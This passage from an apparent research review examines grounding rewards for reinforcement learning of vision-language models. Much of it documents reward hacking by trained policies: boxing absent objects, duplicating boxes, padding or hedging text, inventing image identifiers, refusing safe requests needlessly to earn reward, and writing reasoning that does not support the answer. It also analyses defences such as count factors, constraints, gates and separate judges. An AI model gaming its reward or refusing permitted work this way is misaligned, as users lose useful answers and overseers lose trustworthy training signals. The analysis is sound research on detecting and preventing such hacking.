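The 72.7% figure, which comes from GPT-5.4 as the judge, is less certain than it looks. The paper's appendix refers readers to another section for a comparison with human annotations, but that section only reports how the model that marks final answers compares with GPT-5. The appendix also says that repeating an earlier claim counts as incorrect, whereas the judge's prompt says to skip such repetitions. The score also varies widely with the questions. On MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from several viewpoints, it was only 37.3%.

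### Why make grounding a constraint?

As a remedy, Kancheti and colleagues added a bonus for good reasoning to the reward, using the consistency and box scores. This cut inconsistent answers to 4.2%, but accuracy slipped slightly, to 65.0%. Multiplying the rewards together produced more inconsistent answers and lower accuracy than adding them.

A bonus with a fixed weight lets the policy trade one goal for another. If accuracy pays better, it can give up some grounding. FGRPO instead sets a minimum for each property:

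maximise the average task reward, subject to consistency ≥ 0.95, sentence accuracy ≥ 0.95 and box score ≥ 0.7.

(One table in the appendix gives 0.65 for the boxes.) Each minimum has a weight λ, which changes after every batch:

λ ← λ + 0.05 · (minimum − batch average), kept between 0 and 5.

All the weights start at 1. If sentence accuracy averages 0.75 in a batch, its weight rises by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.01. After 100 batches with the same shortfall, the weight would be 2. Once the average exceeds 0.95, the weight starts to fall, and training can concentrate on whatever still falls short.

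The consistency and sentence scores count towards these averages only when the answer is right. Otherwise, the policy could meet the minimums with careful reasoning that leads to wrong answers.

Finally, FGRPO computes a separate advantage for each score and adds them up, using the weights:

A = A_task + λ_C · A_C + λ_S · A_S + λ_G · A_G,

where C stands for consistency, S for sentences and G for boxes. The example below has four answers whose box scores hardly differ. It leaves out the other two scores and sets λ_G to 1. A wrong answer in the right format has a task reward of 0.5.

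| Answer | Task reward | Box score | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, FGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, slightly better boxes | 1 | 0.62 | +1.08 | +2 |
| Right, slightly worse boxes | 1 | 0.58 | +0.92 | 0 |
| Wrong, slightly better boxes | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Wrong, slightly worse boxes | 0.5 | 0.58 | −1.08 | −2 |

When the rewards are added before advantages are computed, the box score has little effect. When advantages are computed separately for each reward, a difference of 0.04 in the box score counts as much as getting the answer right. (FGRPO then rescales the totals, which doesn't change their proportions here.) This gives grounding more influence on training, but it can also amplify noise in a judge's scores. If all the answers in a group have the same box score, that score has no effect under either method.

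### What the constraint changed

The table shows accuracy and inconsistency for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and boxes as an added bonus | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and boxes multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| FGRPO, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| FGRPO, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
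| FGRPO, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Sentence accuracy rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, and from 37.3% to 60.1% on MindCube. Qwen3-VL 30B judged the sentences in training and GPT-5.4 judged them in testing, so the policy didn't improve merely by learning one judge's quirks. Visible evidence became clearly more accurate but stayed below the 95% minimum set for training, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

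It is also less clear that the constraint itself helped. With fixed weights, FGRPO is in effect a bonus with separate advantages, and this version already had more than half of the accuracy gain and slightly lower inconsistency. Kancheti and colleagues also identify the separate advantages as the main source of the improvement. The added bonus in the table is a somewhat weak comparison because it left out the sentence score.

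More than half of the two-point gain in average accuracy comes from MindCube, where the score rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. On two of the seven tests, FGRPO scored slightly lower than the policy trained on answers alone. The original Qwen2.5-VL, answering without written reasoning, still did better than FGRPO on three tests (MMVP, OmniSpatial and RealWorldQA). Reasoning and accuracy can improve together, but asking the model to write out its reasoning may still lower accuracy on some questions.

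### Does the answer depend on the evidence?

When an answer contradicts the reasoning shown, that reasoning may not have produced it. Kancheti and colleagues found that models trained to show visual evidence can describe it accurately and still give answers that don't follow from it. TreeVGR, whose training included IoU rewards for its boxes, got 81.9% of its visual sentences right, compared with 72.7% for ordinary GRPO. Yet its reasoning failed to support its answer for 26.0% of questions, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO. For ViGoRL, which attaches image coordinates to its reasoning steps, the figure was 16.2%.

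A contradiction between a policy's reasoning and its answer is evidence that the reasoning didn't produce the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did. The policy might draw its answer from the reasoning, or it might settle on an answer early and write reasoning to match. The text could be identical in both cases, so a judge who reads only the text can't tell them apart. FGRPO lowers the rate of visible contradictions to 1.7%, which helps readers, but this doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answers in the remaining cases.

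Sun and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input, fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant evidence. EVisRAG had both the highest share and the highest accuracy of the models compared. However, this is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, and a model can give a region a lot of weight without its answer depending on what is there.

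The gains from Zhang and colleagues' box reward suggest some connection between boxes and answers. But learning to draw boxes may improve the model's perception in general, which would raise accuracy even if its answers did not depend on the particular boxes it drew. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether moving or covering the boxes changed the answers.

The cut-and-continue experiment with Perceval changes the reasoning by removing false claims. This method did better than majority voting, which is consistent with the idea that earlier claims influence the answer. But the checker also chose which outputs got another attempt, and this alone could account for some of the gain.

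A more direct test would change the evidence and leave everything else alone. Suppose a model boxes the awning and answers that it is green. Researchers could then make three changes, one at a time:

1. Recolour the awning red.
2. Recolour an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture.
3. Keep the original picture, but change the coordinates in the reasoning so that the box surrounds the shop next door, and let the model continue from there.

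Recolouring is better than covering the awning with a grey patch, which might simply prompt the answer "grey". The effect of the cited region is

share of answers that change after edit 1 − share that change after edit 2.

In a hypothetical example, if 70% of answers change after the first edit and 10% after the second, the effect is 60 percentage points, and the answers clearly depend on the region. They may still not depend on the box, because the model could be using the awning regardless of the coordinates it writes. The third change tests whether the box matters. If the answer stays "green" with the box around the wrong shop, the written coordinates had little influence on it.

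Whether a model used the box it gives as evidence matters more for diagnosing mistakes than for checking answers. Someone who only wants to know the colour of an awning can check it by looking inside a correct box, even if the model never used that box. But if the box didn't influence the answer, someone investigating why the model made a mistake may fix the wrong thing.

TLDR's speed-up with marked words doesn't show whether boxes help people catch errors. A box around a green awning makes the claim "the awning is red" easy to reject. But if the model counts three chairs and boxes them, a reader may be less likely to notice a fourth chair at the edge of the picture. A fair test would include both kinds of error and compare readers who see the boxes with readers who see only the text.

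## Can a policy earn a grounding reward without better grounding?

Training optimizes a policy for reward, and if the policy can earn more reward without describing the image more accurately, the result is reward hacking. Sun and colleagues encountered this with a reward that gave each answer a single score. Finer-grained rewards prevent some kinds of hacking but can allow new ones, because a policy may do well on one part of the score and neglect the rest.

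| What the reward counts | A cheap way to improve the score | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects that the text names | List objects and say nothing useful about them | "Woman, waiter, table, awning, door" |
| Real objects that a box covers | Draw boxes everywhere | Forty boxes, three of them on chairs |
| Claims that the image contradicts | Write claims that the image can't contradict | "The awning is possibly red or green" |
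| Errors of any kind | Say less | "A café" |

The problem is older than vision-language models. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) describes captioning models trained on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. CIDEr penalises short captions, so the models padded theirs with common phrases, producing captions such as "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". SPICE, which compares the facts in two captions, had a different loophole because it accepted duplicate facts.

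### Boxes for absent objects

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) documented a clear case of a policy earning reward without better grounding in object detection. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO. Each prompt listed several descriptions, some of which matched nothing in the image, and the policy had to return a labelled box for every match. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), calculated with COCO's official scoring program.

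That program skips any category that has no object in the image. Suppose the prompt asks for chairs and dogs, and the café has three chairs and no dog. The program averages over chairs alone, so a policy that boxes the three chairs perfectly gets a reward of 1 even if it also boxes a dog. Boxing absent categories doesn't lower the reward, and the policy learned to box everything in the prompt. Its outputs became much longer, especially without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

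Shen and colleagues fixed this by also counting boxes:

R = min(1, number of real objects / number of predicted boxes) · mAP.

The extra box for the dog lowers the reward to 3/4. The next table shows scores on a subset of COCO and on OVDEval, a detection benchmark that includes plausible but absent objects.

| Reward | COCO, mAP | COCO, precision | COCO, recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
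| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the count factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP lowered mAP. The test calculates it over the whole set of images, where every category occurs somewhere and false boxes count. (The paper's text gives 57.57 for the last precision score, but its results tables give 67.34.)

The count factor leaves a smaller loophole. A policy that misses one of the three chairs can box a dog instead and keep the factor at 1.

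### Duplicates, huge boxes and irrelevant reasoning

*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), the TreeVGR paper, found a similar problem with recall. Its first box reward scored each real object by its best IoU with any predicted box, and the policy started listing all possible boxes. The paper therefore added a precision term that scores each predicted box by its best IoU with any real object.

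This combination still doesn't penalize duplicates. If the policy boxes one chair with an IoU of 0.9 and also boxes an empty patch of floor, its precision is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. Drawing the good box five times raises precision to (5 × 0.9 + 0)/6 = 0.75. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) avoids this by matching each real object with only one box. If unmatched boxes count as 0, precision in the example falls to 0.9/6 = 0.15. *PointRL* (2026) applies the same idea to points, checking for duplicates and for the right number of points.

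Zheng and colleagues found that rewarding precision alone lets a policy miss objects. *DIP-R1* (2025) addresses this with a reward that is large only when precision and recall are both high.

A policy may also leave a loophole in its reward unused. *MedForge* (2026) trains a model to find forged regions in medical images and rewards it for covering the forged region, without penalising extra area, so a box around the whole image would in principle earn the full reward. *MedForge* checked the model's boxes on 20,000 correctly detected forgeries and found an average IoU of 32%. The boxes were often loose, but training had improved them.

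*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that IoU is hard to game when the answer is a single box, because overlap with the correct box is almost exactly the goal. But IoU doesn't measure the quality of the text that accompanies the box. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) shows a policy trained only on IoU that draws a reasonable box after irrelevant reasoning. Training then reinforces the whole output, including the reasoning.

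*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a verifier to mark errors with boxes that a rule can check. The paper claims that this inherently prevents reward hacking, but that seems too strong given the VLM-R1 results.

### Fluent, padded and vague text

Some text rewards test whether a caption is useful by having a language model that can't see the image answer questions from the caption alone. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers. A longer caption covers more possible questions, so *CapRL++* (2026) adds a length penalty as a precaution against padding. A policy could also solve the problem first and put the answer in its description. As a precaution against this, *Visionary-R1* (2025) instructs the scoring model to filter out such text.

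*VIG-RL* (2026) reports an actual failure in a policy that writes answers from retrieved documents and inserts relevant images by their identifiers. When a model judge provided the only reward, the text scored 80.5, but the image F1 score fell to 0.0 because the policy invented the identifiers. Adding a rule that checked the images brought F1 to 77.6, and a further reward for retrieving the right evidence raised it to 84.2.

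Vagueness and silence are documented too. Policies in *ClaimDiff-RL* hedged until a penalty discouraged it, and whole-answer rewards shortened their captions.

### Rewarding refusals, reference words and visible objects

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same task. They trained Qwen3-VL at four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, with GRPO. Each item pairs an image with a request, and the policy should answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. The rewards used progressively more information:

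- **Outcome-only** considers only whether the policy refuses. On a risky item, refusing earns 3 and answering −3. On a benign item, answering earns 1.5 and refusing −1.5.
- **Answer-aware** gives refusals less weight and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware** also gives a bonus for naming things on a list of what the image shows. It deducts points for words that appear neither on that list nor in the reference answer.

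The outcome-only reward favours refusing when in doubt. If an item has a probability p of being risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 items (36%) are risky, so a policy that ignored the images and refused everything would score higher than one that answered everything.

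A version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters judged the results. It labelled an output as hacking if the output refused needlessly, gave a generic answer that ignored the request, or tried to look safe instead of doing the task. Yao and colleagues define two rates:

hacking rate = share of the trained policy's outputs that the judge labels as hacking

newly rewarded failure rate = the same share, but only among outputs with a higher training reward than the starting model's output for the same item.

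Suppose the judge labels 25 of 100 outputs as hacking, and 18 of those 25 are among the 60 outputs that gained reward. The hacking rate is then 25% overall and 30% among outputs that gained reward. When the second rate is higher, the gains in reward went disproportionately to failures.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern with both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, at 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The rate doesn't quite show this, because it may include items that the starting model had also failed. A policy that merely shortened a needless refusal could gain reward and count as a newly rewarded failure. Such cases may be rare, since 88% of the starting model's training examples were benign requests with normal answers.

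These are the hacking rates on items with a clear label.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The reference answer reduced hacking at every size, but adding visual evidence increased it again. Yao and colleagues then tried visual evidence on chart questions, with a vision-language judge instead of the keyword check, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

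### Does the verifier's reliability explain the result?

The keyword check is weak. Its bonus is 1.5 times the square root of the share of listed items that appear in the answer. If the café's list has 16 items, including "waiter", "green" and "door", the sentence "The waiter has a green door" earns 1.5 × √(3/16) = 0.65. The sentence also avoids the penalty because all its content words are on the list.

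But the reward may have done more harm by penalising good answers than by encouraging lists of objects. After weighting, the bonus is at most 0.75, while the penalty for unlisted words can reach 1.6. An accurate answer loses reward if it calls the waiter a "server" or mentions a detail that the list omits.

The hacking rate can't distinguish between these explanations because the judge's criteria are mostly about refusals and generic answers. The keyword penalty should discourage needless refusals, since words such as "sorry" and "assist" are unlikely to be on the list.

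The comparison between verifiers has further problems:

- The keyword check was used on safety requests and the judge on charts, so the task changed along with the verifier.
- The chart reward replaced the separate bonus and penalty with a single grounding score, so the formula changed as well.
- The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the grounding scores in chart training and was also the evaluation judge. A policy that learned what this model accepts could appear to hack less without being better grounded. (The paper's appendix says the evaluation judge was never used in training, which contradicts its main text.)
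- No large-scale human labelling checked the judge's decisions.

The differences are also small. The safety test has 320 items, so the increase at 2 billion parameters is about seven outputs, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The differences go in the same direction at all four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but if the two rewards were equally good, this would still happen about one time in eight. The results with ambiguous requests are stronger. At 2 billion parameters, the hacking rate on a 512-item test was 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and 36.7% with the evidence-aware one. The paper doesn't describe the chart data, so it is hard to say whether a drop of 1.5 points is meaningful.

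Reliability is still a plausible explanation, but a model judge isn't always the better verifier. In *VIG-RL*, the policy exploited the judge, and a simple rule solved the problem. A rule can fully verify an image identifier, but a list of keywords can't verify that the waiter stands in front of the woman. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with human labels for the results, would test Yao and colleagues' conclusion properly.

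### Gates

Yao and colleagues recommend gates as one alternative to keyword rewards. A gate withholds a reward or an update until the policy passes a check. In *MG-Thinker* (2026), which locates objects across several images, a box earns an IoU reward only if the policy has chosen the right image. The reward is also 0 when the IoU is 0.1 or less, so that degenerate boxes get no credit.

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a gate for reasoning called PEARL. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple visual questions for each training problem. For "How many chairs would be empty if the waiter sat down?", the checklist might include "How many chairs are empty now?" and "Is the waiter standing?"

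In PEARL, the policy answers the checklist five times, and a rule marks the answers. Let P be the average share of correct answers. If P is 0, training skips the reasoning problem. Otherwise, the policy writes five reasoned answers, and PEARL multiplies their advantages by min(P, 0.5). The checklist answers also earn their own reward.

This gate is easy to pass. With four questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, although the advantages are then multiplied by only 0.05. Getting half the checklist right gives the same weight as getting all of it right.

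A bigger limitation is that the policy answers the checklist separately from the reasoning problem, and all five reasoned answers get the same multiplier. If one answer counts the chairs correctly and another miscounts them but reaches the right result by luck, both get the same positive advantage. PEARL shifts training towards images the policy can read, but it doesn't distinguish grounded from ungrounded reasoning about the same image.

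Zhang and colleagues added the parts of PEARL one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy is the average over six reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 44.2% |
| With a reward for the checklist | 45.8% |
| Also with example filtering and no penalty for leaving the original model | 46.7% |
| Also with the gate and the multiplier | 47.9% |

The gate and multiplier account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points, although accuracy on one benchmark, LogicVista, fell from 54.0% to 51.9% with them. In a run that gave the checklist reward no weight, average accuracy was only 44.8%. If the gate was still active in that run, it does little without the checklist reward. A longer checklist based on a full description of the image also did worse, at 45.5%.

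PEARL also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. It raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 63.5%, while plain GRPO lowered it to 61.1%.

None of these figures measures how often the policy hacked the reward. The team got more direct evidence on WeMath, one of the six benchmarks, by separating misreadings of the image from faulty reasoning. Plain GRPO reduced reasoning errors but left misreadings almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. PEARL's policy evidently read the images better, but it may still have guessed when it misread them.

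### Constraints, penalties and a second judge

Kancheti and colleagues set minimum scores for grounding, which stop a policy from trading grounding for accuracy. But a judge still decides whether the sentences match the image, so a policy could meet the minimums with false sentences that the judge accepts.

Penalties for hedging, repetition or length are easy to add, but each covers only one kind of hack. *ClaimDiff-RL* also has its judge count repeated content as an error. All of Yao and colleagues' safety rewards penalised length and repetition, yet hacking still reached 42.6%.

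The length penalty may have encouraged refusals. It deducts 0.01 per word, so a 100-word answer loses 1.0 and an eight-word refusal loses only 0.08. Under the outcome-only reward, this difference lowers the probability of risk at which refusing becomes worthwhile from 33% to 23%.

The training algorithm also affects how often a policy hacks the reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave the highest reward for one exact refusal phrase. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's rate is lower because its division by the group's standard deviation dilutes extreme rewards.

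Evaluating a policy with a different judge from the one used in training can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. If the policy has learned to exploit only the training judge, the second judge's scores won't rise as much. Kancheti and colleagues used separate judges for this reason, while *ClaimDiff-RL* used Gemini for both training and evaluation, with GPT-5.2 as a cross-check. A second judge won't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as the preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found in judges from several companies.

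### Does any defence survive long training?

Reward hacking may not show up in short training runs. When Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward, the reward kept rising while the judged quality of the answers kept falling.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the problem either. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) studied policies trained with GRPO on rewards for correct answers and the right format. Benchmark scores improved even when training provided no visual information. Long training on real images could weaken grounding while the benchmark gains remained.

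The paper's remedy is to choose tasks that the policy can't solve without the image. On crowded scenes, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a target rose from 42.5% to 87.5% with training, but was zero when grey canvases replaced the test images. Policies trained on grey canvases showed almost none of this gain after 30 steps, even when tested on real images. When the training images came with a caption that gave away the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, even with the same reward and amount of training.

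The other defences have had little testing of this kind. VLM-R1's count factor kept outputs short throughout training, but training lasted only two epochs (passes through the data). PEARL's results measure accuracy after training, but not how grounding changes during training. The policies in *ClaimDiff-RL* got worse after 200 steps, even with claim-based rewards.
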